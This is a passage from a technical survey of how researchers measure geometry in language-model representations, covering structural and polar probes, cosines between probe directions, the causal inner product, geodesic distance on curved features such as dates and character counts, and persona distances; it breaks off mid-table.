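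They say this last result preserves the syntactic distances, which is too strong. In "The cat chased the mouse", the first "the" attaches to "cat" and the second to "mouse" by the same type of link. If the two links are parallel and equally long, the vector between the two copies of "the" equals the vector between "cat" and "mouse", so its squared length is 2. But the two copies of "the" are four steps apart in the tree. An exact tree embedding requires a separate perpendicular axis for every link in a sentence, while the polar code requires links of the same type to share an axis. These requirements can't both be met exactly in a sentence that contains the same type of link twice. The spanning tree is correct either way, so the score couldn't show the conflict.

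Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, moved from grammar to meaning. They gave language models short descriptions of five kinds of structure: variables ordered by size, objects on a grid, people who help or follow one another, family trees and metro maps. The target distance between two entities is the number of relations on the shortest path between them. This set-up handles the word-order problem well because the descriptions state the relations in random order and the probe reads the entities' vectors from a separate list at the end of the prompt.

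In Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances peaked at about 0.80 in the middle layers but stayed near zero in a randomly initialised copy, a much clearer contrast than in the original syntax experiments. Scores also rose with model size and the amount of training. Performance fell as the number of entities grew. It also fell substantially when the entities' names were absent from the probe's training data, though it stayed well above chance.

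The probe's loss here rewards only the correct order of distances, and Diego-Simón and colleagues say that it doesn't assume equal spacing. They also warn that no flat space can represent a whole family tree or metro map in this code. Even on the grid, the order of straight-line distances can differ from the order of step counts. Two objects three squares apart in a row are 3 apart by both measures, while two objects separated by two squares across and two up are four steps apart but only 2.83 apart in a straight line. A model with a perfect flat map of a large grid would therefore put some pairs in the wrong order by step count, so a correlation below 1 need not mean that the map is distorted.

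### Fitting candidate shapes to a feature

Trees are only one possible set of targets. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, let the researcher propose several shapes for a feature and compare how well they fit. Each input has a label $y$, such as a date rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the year, and each shape is a formula for the distance between two labels. For a line the distance is $|y_i - y_j|$. For a circle it is the chord,

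$$d(y_i,y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi\min(|y_i-y_j|,\ 1-|y_i-y_j|)\big),$$

which makes 31 December a neighbour of 1 January. For clusters it is 0 within a category and 1 between categories. The method then finds a linear map $W$ to three dimensions that minimises

$$\sum_{i<j}\Big(\|W(x_i-x_j)\|^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\Big)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the representation of input $i$. The score for each shape is its stress on held-out inputs: the squared error in the distances, divided by the sum of the squared target distances. Squaring both sides of the comparison means that the method fits ordinary distances, not squared ones as the structural probe does.

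Tiblias and colleagues applied this to expressions of time in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using prompts about what three people did and when. A circle fitted calendar dates best when the question was who did something first, but clusters fitted best when it was whose date fell in a given season. This suggests that the arrangement of the same dates depends on the task. Tiblias and colleagues warn that stress scores for different shapes often lie close together, so they repeat the fit many times on different splits of the data and prefer a shape only if it scores best and differs significantly from every other candidate.

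Statistical tests can't remove the freedom in $W$, however. If a model stored the dates on a long, thin ellipse, $W$ could squash the ellipse into a perfect circle, and the stress would be zero even though the model's own distances were very different from those on a circle. More than one shape can also fit perfectly. If a model stores the date $t$ on a helix, as $(t,\ \cos 2\pi t,\ \sin 2\pi t)$, a map that keeps the first coordinate gives an exact line and a map that keeps the other two gives an exact circle, so there is no single answer to whether the dates are on a line or a circle.

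One candidate measures distance in steps around the circle, so each of four evenly spaced points is 1 from its neighbours and 2 from the point opposite. No points in flat space have exactly these distances, by the same midpoint argument as for the star: both neighbours of a point would have to sit halfway between it and its opposite, yet they are 2 apart. If this candidate fits worse than the chord version, the reason may be that no linear map could produce its distances.

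Finally, the number of distinct values matters, because a linear map has a lot of freedom when there are fewer points than dimensions. If the average vectors for the 365 dates are in general position in a space of thousands of dimensions, some $W$ puts them on a circle in calendar order, and another does the same in a shuffled order. The problem is limited in practice because vectors for the same date vary from prompt to prompt, and a map that relies on tiny differences between the averages will magnify this variation. Still, testing on new prompts with dates used in training is a weak test of whether the representations have a particular shape. A stronger test is to leave some dates out of training, or to check that a shuffled calendar fits much worse than the real one.

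## Do angles between probe directions show how concepts are related?

A distance probe learns one map from many pairs of inputs, but most claims about how a model relates its concepts rely on a separate linear probe for each concept. Researchers treat each probe's weight vector as the concept's direction and use the cosine between two directions to measure how similarly the model represents the concepts. However, the probes' predictions don't determine this cosine. A weight vector also only gives a direction for reading a concept, and the model may store the concept along a quite different one.

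### Six probes for moral concepts

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) applied the method to Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each concern had 40 pairs of sentences, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe per concern at every layer of three open OLMo models to distinguish the moral sentences from the neutral ones.

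In the smallest model, OLMo-2 1B, every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, so accuracy could not show how the concerns relate, but the probes' weight vectors might. An average cosine near 1 between these vectors would mean the model has a single detector for moral content, and an average near 0 would mean it has six unrelated ones. The average was between 0.23 and 0.27 at the layers where the directions were reliable. It was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 within 5,000 training steps and then fell slowly to 0.29.

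Whether a cosine of 0.26 is high depends on the comparison. Six probes for sentiment, style, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, built in the same way, had an average cosine of 0.013. But when Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, the average rose to 0.53. The choice of neutral sentences can therefore change the cosine more than the choice between moral and non-moral concepts does.

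Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the moral directions share a component that the matched non-moral ones lack, but concedes that it might reflect emotional charge rather than morality. The shared component might also arise because the six moral concerns belong to one category, while tense and sentiment do not. Probes for six sports, for example, might share a component just as large.

Each probe also had only 64 training sentences for its 2,048 weights, so at least 1,984 independent directions are perpendicular to every training representation. Adding any multiple of such a direction to the weights changes the cosines without changing any prediction on the training data. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on resampled sentences, the new directions at layers 6 to 15 nearly always had an average cosine above 0.8 with the originals. Sampling noise is therefore an unlikely explanation,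 but every retrained probe used the same training procedure, which could favour the same directions each time.

### What a change of coordinates does to the angle

More data would not answer this question. Two probes with weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are at right angles. The coordinate change $A = \text{diag}(4, 0.5)$ from the earlier worked example maps the representation $(3,1)$ to $(12, 0.5)$. To keep the probes' predictions the same, we multiply their weights by the inverse transpose of $A$, $\text{diag}(0.25, 2)$.

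| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ | $(0.25,2)$ and $(0.25,-2)$ |
| Predictions for the representation above | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Cosine between the probes | 0 | −0.97 |
| Shifts between two groups of inputs | $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ | $(4,0.5)$ and $(4,-0.5)$ |
| Cosine between the shifts | 0 | 0.97 |

The probes now make two unrelated concepts look like near opposites. The last two rows are for concept directions found another way, by subtracting the average representation of inputs without the concept from the average of inputs with it. The stretch multiplies these differences by $A$ itself, so they make the same two concepts look almost identical.

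Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make this point more generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Probe weights and shifts are different kinds of object, even though code stores both as lists of numbers, and no rule can convert one into the other consistently under all changes of coordinates. An inner product (a rule for lengths and angles) makes the conversion possible, but then one has to justify the inner product. They observe that the usual evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, such as cosines, depends on an inner product, although the usual formulations of the hypothesis don't.

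If two probes' weight vectors aren't parallel, a suitable $A$ can give them any angle except 0° and 180°. If the six moral and six non-moral directions are linearly independent, some $A$ swaps the pairwise cosines within the moral set with those within the non-moral set, without changing any prediction.

The trained network does have definite coordinates, and the cosine of 0.26 is a fact about them. How much freedom the architecture leaves depends on where one reads the vector. Normalisation rules out many stretches of the residual stream, as we saw. Attention blocks are less restrictive. They compare a "query" vector $q$ with a "key" vector $k$ through the dot product $q \cdot k$, and for any invertible $\Lambda$,

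$$(\Lambda q)\cdot(\Lambda^{-\top}k) = q\cdot k .$$

One can therefore stretch all the queries and compensate in the keys without changing the model's later computations. Yao and colleagues conclude that the model's function doesn't determine the ordinary angles between queries or between keys. Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it.

One kind of angle between probes survives every change of coordinates. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representations, the correlation between the outputs of two probes is

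$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\ \sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}},$$

and the factors of $A$ cancel as they did for whitened distance. It equals the plain cosine when the representations vary equally in all directions. But it depends on the inputs. If the test sentences about care often also concern sanctity, the two probes' outputs will correlate even if the model treats the concepts as unrelated.

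### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) look for an inner product that depends on the language rather than on a sample of inputs. They define a concept as a contrast that a model can express by swapping one token for another, such as "king" for "queen". A concept's direction is the difference between unembeddings that its token pairs share. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other. For example, changing "king" to "queen" changes the gender but not the language, and changing "king" to the French "roi" changes the language but not the gender.

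Park and colleagues require causally separable concepts to be perpendicular, and they call any inner product with this property a causal inner product. The version they use weights by the inverse covariance of the unembeddings. If $\Gamma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary, and $u$ and $v$ are two differences between unembeddings, then

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \Gamma^{-1} v .$$

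A change of coordinates that preserves the outputs turns $u$ into $A^{-\top}u$ and $\Gamma$ into $A^{-\top}\Gamma A^{-1}$. The inverse of the new covariance is $A\,\Gamma^{-1}A^\top$, so

$$(A^{-\top}u)^\top\,(A\,\Gamma^{-1}A^\top)\,(A^{-\top}v) = u^\top \Gamma^{-1} v .$$

The same holds for the weights of final-layer probes, which transform in the same way. If $\Gamma$ is the identity matrix before the stretch in the table, it is $\text{diag}(1/16, 4)$ afterwards, and the inner product of the two probes is still $16 \times 0.0625 - 0.25 \times 4 = 0$.

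This solves the coordinate problem, but many other inner products pass the same test. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the causal inner product through an invertible change of coordinates and notes that every such change leaves the outputs the same.

Using the inverse covariance as the inner product requires an assumption about the vocabulary. Each token can be described by its values on a full set of causally separable concepts. If these values are uncorrelated across the vocabulary and every concept has the same variance, the inner product that makes the concepts perpendicular is the inverse covariance, up to a scale factor. The assumption can fail even for concepts that a writer can vary freely. For instance, German nouns begin with a capital letter, so being German and being capitalised are correlated across a multilingual vocabulary.

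The choice also implies a squared distance between representations, $(h-h')^\top \Gamma\,(h-h')$. Up to a constant factor, this is the squared logit distance of Nielsen and colleagues, except that it compares two inputs to one model instead of comparing two models. Improbable tokens therefore again count as much as likely ones.

Park and colleagues prove that their inner product converts the directions that probes read into the directions that steering should add, and support the theory with experiments on LLaMA-2. But the method covers only concepts with suitable single-token pairs, which excludes truthfulness, and it applies only to the final layer, so it cannot correct the cosines between moral probes at layer 7.

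### Random concepts are perpendicular too

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Park et al., extends the approach to categories such as "animal". The theory predicts that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and that sibling categories form the corners of a polytope (a many-dimensional polyhedron). Tests on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 WordNet concepts were consistent with these predictions.

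Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raise the main objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran the same analysis on categories of randomly chosen, unrelated objects and found the same right angles and polytopes. Random, untrained unembeddings also gave the same results. The vectors for joy and sadness were perpendicular rather than opposite, but this is weaker evidence than the random categories, because opposites often occur in similar contexts and need not have opposite vectors.

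A short calculation shows why meaning isn't needed. Suppose whitening has made all the token vectors perpendicular, with length one. Let $p$ be the average vector of any $P$ tokens, and $c$ the average of any $C$ tokens chosen from among them. Then

$$p\cdot p = \frac{1}{P}, \qquad p\cdot c = C \times \frac{1}{PC} = \frac{1}{P}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p\cdot(c-p) = 0 .$$

The predicted right angle between the "animal" vector and the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors holds for any set of tokens and any subset of it.

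A real vocabulary has too many tokens for all their vectors to be perpendicular, but in high dimensions most pairs are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random vectors of length one is a sum of $n$ small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. Its average is 0 and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.022 in the 2,048 dimensions of the Gemma model. Polytopes arise just as easily. Four points that don't lie in the same plane are always the corners of a tetrahedron, and in 2,048 dimensions a handful of category vectors will almost never lie in the same plane.

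The objection means that the right angles and polytopes are not evidence that a model has organised its concepts into a hierarchy. It doesn't affect the proof that the causal inner product stays the same under a change of coordinates, or the finding that probes can read these concepts. It also doesn't explain why the moral probes' average cosine is about twelve standard deviations above what random directions would give.

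There is still other evidence of hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a more specific prediction from how often words appear near each other. In the vectors for words from a WordNet taxonomy, the leading principal components should separate the broadest branches, and later components should separate finer ones. The prediction holds for word2vec and extends well to large language models. There is no reason to expect this order in an arbitrary grouping of words. But fully whitening the same words would erase the order, because it depends on some directions having more variance than others, and whitening is designed to remove those differences.

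### Reading directions and encoding directions

Even in fixed coordinates, a concept can have two directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate them. Suppose a representation is a sum of features, $h = \sum_j z_j a_j$, where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its encoding direction. A probe with reading direction $b_i$ then outputs

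$$b_i \cdot h = \sum_j z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j).$$

A linear probe with reading direction $b_i$ reads feature $i$ correctly if $b_i \cdot a_i$ is 1 and $b_i \cdot a_j$ is 0 for every other feature $j$, where $a_i$ is the direction that encodes feature $i$. The encoding directions don't have to be perpendicular to each other, and neither do the reading directions.

For example, suppose a model encodes "cat" along $(1,0)$ and "happy" along $(1,1)$. The probes $(1,-1)$ for "cat" and $(0,1)$ for "happy" read both concepts without error. The encoding directions have a cosine of 0.71 and the probes have a cosine of −0.71, so the concepts look similar or opposed depending on which pair one compares.

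Proposition 9 of the same paper takes this to an extreme. Start with vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$, $a^*$ and $b^*$, all of length one and perpendicular to one another, and set

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^* .$$

The terms with $a^*$ and $b^*$ vanish from every product $b_i \cdot a_j$, so the probes work perfectly for any $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$, the cosine between a feature's reading and encoding directions is 0.01, while the cosine between any two reading directions, or any two encoding directions, is 0.99. Garg and colleagues use nearly perpendicular vectors instead, which allows far more features than dimensions. The probes are then no longer exact, but their error is small if few features are active at once.

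In this construction, the large component that all the probes share detects no differences between representations, because no representation varies along $b^*$. A high average cosine between probes therefore doesn't prove that the model represents a concept common to them. A penalty on large weights would discourage this component, since it lengthens the probes' weight vectors without improving any prediction.

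Proposition 11 gives a condition that rules out the extreme case. If no reading or encoding vector is longer than $\gamma$, and the probes' error is below $\epsilon$, then a feature's reading and encoding directions have a cosine of at least $(1-\epsilon)/\gamma^2$. This follows from dividing $b_i\cdot a_i$, which is at least $1-\epsilon$, by the two lengths. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 and $\epsilon$ approaches 0, the two directions coincide and different features become perpendicular. But the guarantee weakens quickly. With $\gamma = 1.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, different features can still have a cosine of up to 0.59. The condition also depends on the choice of metric, because a change of coordinates can alter the vectors' lengths.

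The moral study shows a smaller version of the gap in a real model. When Reblitz-Richardson replaced probe weights with differences between average representations, the new direction for each concern had a cosine of only about 0.7 with the old one. Both methods showed some overlap between concerns, but the amount differed. At the first layer, the average cosine between concerns was 0.41 with differences and 0.22 with probe weights.

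### A family of probes along a curve

So far each concept has had one direction. *The Shape of Beliefs*, by Raphaël Sarfati and co-workers, studies a quantity that varies continuously and compares probes for it with the representations they read. The prompts are lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. After about 100 numbers, the small language model Llama-3.2-1B gives next-number probabilities that closely match the distribution. Since each number from 0 to 999 is a single token, the model's output directly gives its estimate of the mean and spread.

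The researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 and kept the standard deviation at 100. The representations traced a smooth but strongly curved line. When the researchers varied the standard deviation instead, the representations traced a second curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. Other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families showed similar curves.

At each layer they then trained a classifier with one weight vector for each of the nine means. Accuracy rose from 87% at the first layer to 99% at the last. The weight vectors changed gradually as the mean changed, and the researchers could approximate the vector for 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. They call such a family of weight vectors a linear field probe. The weight vectors have a simpler geometry than the representations. The researchers stress that the probes' geometry describes which directions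 matter for telling the means apart, not where the representations lie.

In a made-up example, a model places the nine means evenly on a straight line, at the points $(t, 1)$ with $t$ running from −2 to 2. A classifier with weights $(m, -m^2/2)$ for the mean at $t = m$ is always right, because its score is highest where $m = t$. The weight vectors lie on a parabola, even though the means lie on a straight line. Their cosines don't follow distance either. The cosine between the vectors for 300 and 550 is −0.51, but it is 0 for 300 and 700, whose means are farther apart.

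These cosines aren't unique, because adding the same vector to all nine weight vectors leaves the probabilities unchanged, as with unembeddings. Adding $(0,5)$, for example, changes the two cosines to 0.77 and 0.38, and 700 is now less similar to 300 than 550 is. The researchers used weight decay, which selects one set of weight vectors by penalising their Euclidean length.

They also found that a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked worse the further along the curve they applied it, and took this as a sign of curvature. This is weak evidence by itself, because even on a straight line, a probe with its threshold at 325 would fail to separate 400 from 450, since both lie above the threshold.

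The steering experiment is better evidence. The researchers took representations for a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average representations for 700 and 300. If the representations were evenly spaced along a straight line, this would give the representation for 500. The output's mean did move to 500, but its spread grew well beyond 100. When they instead moved the representations along a smooth curve fitted through the averages for the intermediate means, the output's mean shifted to 500 and its spread stayed close to 100.

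Adding the difference between the probe's weight vectors for 700 and 300 also distorted the spread. Following the weight vectors as they gradually turned kept it steady, but only between about 300 and 500. The straight segment from 300 to 700 therefore passes through representations that the model doesn't produce for any of the intermediate means, so its length is a doubtful measure of how far apart the model places 300 and 700.

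## Which distance counts when representations lie on a curved surface?

When the straight line between two representations leaves the curve that the model's representations follow, the natural alternative is to measure distance along the curve. This geodesic distance often matches the spacing between the feature's values when the straight-line distance doesn't. But it matches only if the representation moves along the curve at a steady rate as the feature changes. Even then, the curve may not encode the feature, because some of the best-known shapes, such as the circle of months, could be a side effect of which words tend to occur together.

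### Path length and speed

The helix from the earlier example stores a number $z$ at $(z,\ 5\cos 2\pi z,\ 5\sin 2\pi z)$. As $z$ grows, the point moves at a speed of

$$\sqrt{1 + (10\pi\sin 2\pi z)^2 + (10\pi\cos 2\pi z)^2} = \sqrt{1 + 100\pi^2} \approx 31.4 .$$

The speed is the same everywhere, so the geodesic distance between two numbers is 31.4 times their difference. It is 15.7 from 0 to 0.5 and 31.4 from 0 to 1. The corresponding chord lengths are 10.0 and 1.0, which wrongly place 0 closer to 1 than to 0.5.

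Geodesic distance corrects for bending in a curve but not for stretching along it, so it misrepresents differences in the underlying variable if the representation moves along the curve at a varying speed as that variable changes. In the made-up timeline that placed each year at $(t^2, 0)$, the curve is already straight, so the geodesic and the chord are equal, and both make the last decade almost nineteen times as long as the first.

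A change of coordinates can also make a steady speed uneven. Multiplying the helix's second coordinate by 4 makes the speed vary between about 31 and 126 within every turn. Models with identical outputs can therefore differ in geodesic distances as well as chord lengths.

### When path length matches a feature

Modell and colleagues worked out a condition under which path lengths recover the distances between a feature's values. They treat a representation as a sum of vectors, one for each feature present in the input. Let $\phi(z)$ be the unit vector in the direction of one feature's vector when that feature has the value $z$, and let $d(z,z')$ be the distance between the values $z$ and $z'$.

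Their first hypothesis is that $\phi$ is continuous and maps different values to different directions. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the set of directions then has the same topology as the set of values. For example, a timeline becomes a curve with two ends, and the calendar year becomes a loop.

The second hypothesis is that, for values close to each other, cosine similarity depends only on the distance between them:

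$$\phi(z)\cdot\phi(z') = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big),$$

where $g$ is a smooth function that decreases at zero. The theorem then states that a path of length $L$ through the feature's values corresponds to a path of length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,L$ through representation space. Every path has the same conversion factor, so shortest paths correspond to shortest paths and the two geometries agree up to a choice of unit.

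The proof cuts the path into short steps. For vectors of length one, the squared chord is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so for a short step

$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|^2 = 2\big(g(0) - g(d^2)\big) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2 .$$

Each step therefore has length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$, with an error of at most a constant times $d^2$. With $n$ equal steps, $d = L/n$, so the total error is at most a constant times $n(L/n)^2 = L^2/n$, which goes to zero as the steps get shorter. The calculation does not depend on how similar distant values are.

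For example, each date can be represented as $(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta)/\sqrt2$, where $\theta$ runs once around the year. The cosine similarity of two dates separated by an angle $d$ is $\frac12(\cos d + \cos 2d)$, so both hypotheses hold. The conversion factor is $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$.

| Months apart | Cosine similarity | Chord distance | Geodesic distance |
|---|---|---|---|
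| 1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.66 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 1.73 | 2.48 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 1.73 | 3.31 |
| 5 | −0.18 | 1.54 | 4.14 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.41 | 4.97 |

By cosine or chord distance, January is as close to July as to March, and closer to July than to April. Geodesic distance, however, is proportional to the number of months separating any two.

The theorem relies mostly on its second hypothesis, which requires one function $g$ for the whole feature. This amounts to assuming that the representation moves at a constant speed, which the timeline at $(t^2,0)$ violates. So the theorem shows how to test whether models represent distances faithfully, but doesn't establish that they do. The test looks at nearby values, whose similarities are the easiest to interpret.

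The hypothesis as written is also stricter than the theorem requires. If a curve has constant speed but bends more sharply in some places than in others, the same gap gives different cosines in different places. The curve then fails the hypothesis, even though its path lengths are still correct.

### Years, dates and colours

Modell and colleagues tested the idea on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. They isolated the year in layer 7 representations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then connected each point to its nearest neighbours and used the length of the shortest path through this graph to estimate geodesic distance.

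The order of the years along the curve had a Spearman rank correlation of over 0.99 with their true order. But recent years were further apart than early ones, so the path length between two years was not proportional to the number of years separating them.

The fit was much better when the year was replaced with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. Distances on this scale correlated at 0.99 with the estimated geodesics. The scale makes the decade from 1989 to 1999 about 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. That is a plausible way for a model to organise time, since text from the 2010s contains more about the 1990s than about the 1900s.

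Some scale was guaranteed to fit perfectly, because on any curve that keeps the years in order, the distance between two years can be defined as the length of curve between them. The logarithmic result is still interesting because the formula is simple and its one constant comes from the model's release date rather than from fitting the data. But Modell and colleagues tried it only after equal spacing had failed, so it needs confirmation on other models, using each model's own release date.

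Correlation can also be high when two distances are not proportional. If the years were spaced exactly on the logarithmic scale, geodesic distance would still have a correlation of about 0.93 with the plain number of years. In the second test, on text embeddings of the dates of the year from an OpenAI model, distances around the calendar had a correlation of 0.97 with the estimated geodesics. This supports a circle with roughly even spacing but does not rule out some distortion. Cosine similarity matched calendar distance only for nearby dates. For colour names, arranged by hue, Modell and colleagues consider the match only weakly plausible.

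For the dates and colours, they also had to project the 3,072-dimensional embeddings onto the first few principal components before the distances matched anything simple. They doubt that the discarded components are noise, since these often show clear structure, and suspect that similarity in meaning involves more than position on a calendar or colour wheel. The result therefore applies only to distances in the chosen subspace. Two dates that are close in that subspace could be far apart in the full space, as can two inputs with the same probe output.

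### Errors in estimated path lengths

A nearest-neighbour graph can fail badly when a curve passes close to itself. With ten samples per turn of the helix, consecutive samples are 3.1 apart, but a point one full turn away is at a distance of only 1. The graph therefore joins successive turns, and the estimated distance from 0 to 1 is 1 instead of 31.4. A point's nearest neighbour is the next sample along the curve only if there are at least 32 samples per turn. Modell and colleagues warn that such short-circuits cause enormous errors and that researchers often have to remove the false links by hand.

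Graph distance also depends on the number of neighbours each point is linked to, because more links create more shortcuts. In *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (2026), the average ratio of graph distance to Euclidean distance falls from about 2.4 to about 1.8 as the number of neighbours rises from 10 to 30, in all four embedding models tested. A reported ratio therefore means little unless the number of neighbours is also given.

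If the order of the values is known in advance, researchers can instead fit a smooth curve through their average representations and measure distance along it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses this method, adding up 150 small steps along the fitted surface between each pair of concepts. The method avoids short-circuits, but the fitted shape depends on the researcher's assumption about which values are neighbours.

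### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed study of a curved feature is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks when continuing text with a fixed line width. The model's input is tokens rather than letters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already contains.

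Researchers stripped the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The representation was a twisting curve, although such a high score would also be consistent with a straight line.

Gurnee and colleagues first saw signs of a curve in dictionary features, which are directions that a relative of the sparse autoencoder had learned without labels. They found ten features that were active over overlapping ranges of character counts. One was active when the line had 35–55 characters, and another when it had 45–65. This overlap suggested that the features were approximating a continuous curve piece by piece. They then averaged the layer 2 representations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among these averages, which followed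 a curve that looks like a helix in the first three.

The features' ranges get wider as the count rises. This would fit a curve on which high counts lie closer together than low ones, so geodesic distance may not be proportional to the count either.

As two counts move apart, the cosine similarity between their average vectors falls, becomes negative, and then becomes positive again, as in the table of months. Gurnee and colleagues explain this ripple as the result of packing many values into few dimensions. In 150 dimensions, each count's vector can easily be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. With only five or six dimensions, the best approximation to this arrangement keeps the leading eigenvectors of the ideal similarity matrix. These are smooth waves, and a sum of a few waves can't drop to zero and stay there.

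They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve. In three dimensions, they formed a shape like the seam of a baseball, similar to the curves Modell and colleagues found for dates, colours and years. Two distant counts can therefore have highly similar representations because the curve is packed into few dimensions, rather than because the model treats them alike.

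### What the bending is for

The curve is useful to the model in at least two ways. First, a curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about the same length. On a straight ray, either the gaps between 150 counts would have to be tiny or the largest vectors would have to be very long, and normalisation would remove most of the difference in length anyway.

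The other is comparison. The model has to notice when the character count $i$ approaches the line width $k$. An attention block does this with several attention heads, which work in parallel and each take their own dot products of queries and keys. If the model stored both numbers on a line, the dot product would be proportional to $ik$, which just grows. If it stores them on a circle, as $(\cos ai, \sin ai)$ and $(\cos ak, \sin ak)$, a head can rotate one of them by a fixed angle $a\epsilon$, and the dot product becomes

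$$\cos\big(a(i + \epsilon - k)\big),$$

which peaks when the line has $\epsilon$ characters left. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the actual, more complicated curves. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone can't tell 5 remaining characters from 17.

Each of these heads applies its own linear map and then takes dot products, without computing a path length. The softmax over attention scores suppresses the weaker false matches that the ripples cause. The computation depends on nearby counts being more similar than all others. Geodesic distance summarizes these local similarities well, but that doesn't show that the model measures distance along the curve.

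Later in the network, the geometry is simpler. The representations of the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately, so a plane separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues point out that these numbers have a smaller range, so their representations need less curvature. The same model can store related quantities with different geometries at different depths.

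### The same curve in open models

Similar curves exist in openly available models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes a replication with 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
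| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

In Llama and Qwen, the average vectors turn in the same direction at 98–99% of steps from one count to the next, so the curve is smooth. In GPT-2, which is also poor at predicting line breaks, they do so at only 58% of steps. The count is most readable a few layers later in the open models than in Claude and, unlike in Claude, three dimensions are enough for most of the variance among the averages.

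A low linear probe score does not necessarily mean that a model fails to represent the count. The Gemma 3 family predicts line breaks with 64–75% accuracy, comparable to the other strong models, but a linear probe on Gemma 3 4B reaches an $R^2$ of only 0.49. The model may store the count on a curve from which no linear readout can recover it well.

T-Tech also found that the curve in the stronger models completes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. This is weaker evidence of an internal clock than it looks, because the leading principal components of almost any smooth curve are waves whose length depends on the range of the data, which here was 150 characters. Varying the line width would show whether the period changes with it.

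### Distances between personas

Most concepts, unlike counts and dates, have no obvious scale to compare distances with, so one has to test whether a distance predicts anything. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) did this for personas, the characters a language model is told to play. They gave three models about 2,000 descriptions, such as a conflict-averse paediatrician, and asked each persona 40 questions. They represented each persona as the average activation over the answers minus the average without a persona.

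Their geodesic distance, like earlier methods, follows the shortest route through a nearest-neighbour graph, but it rescales each step by the inverse of the local covariance. A step therefore counts as longer in a direction in which nearby personas rarely differ. As with whitened distance, this rescaling makes the step lengths nearly independent of the choice of coordinates, although the method still uses Euclidean distance to choose neighbours.

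To test it, Xu and colleagues collected the personas' answers to 150 other questions about how they would act and formed 10,000 triplets. Each triplet contains a reference persona, one that behaves similarly and one that behaves very differently. A distance is correct on a triplet if it places the similar persona closer to the reference, so guessing would score 50%.

| Distance | Rescales directions | Follows the graph | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
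|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | no | no | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Mahalanobis | yes | no | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Isomap | no | yes | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
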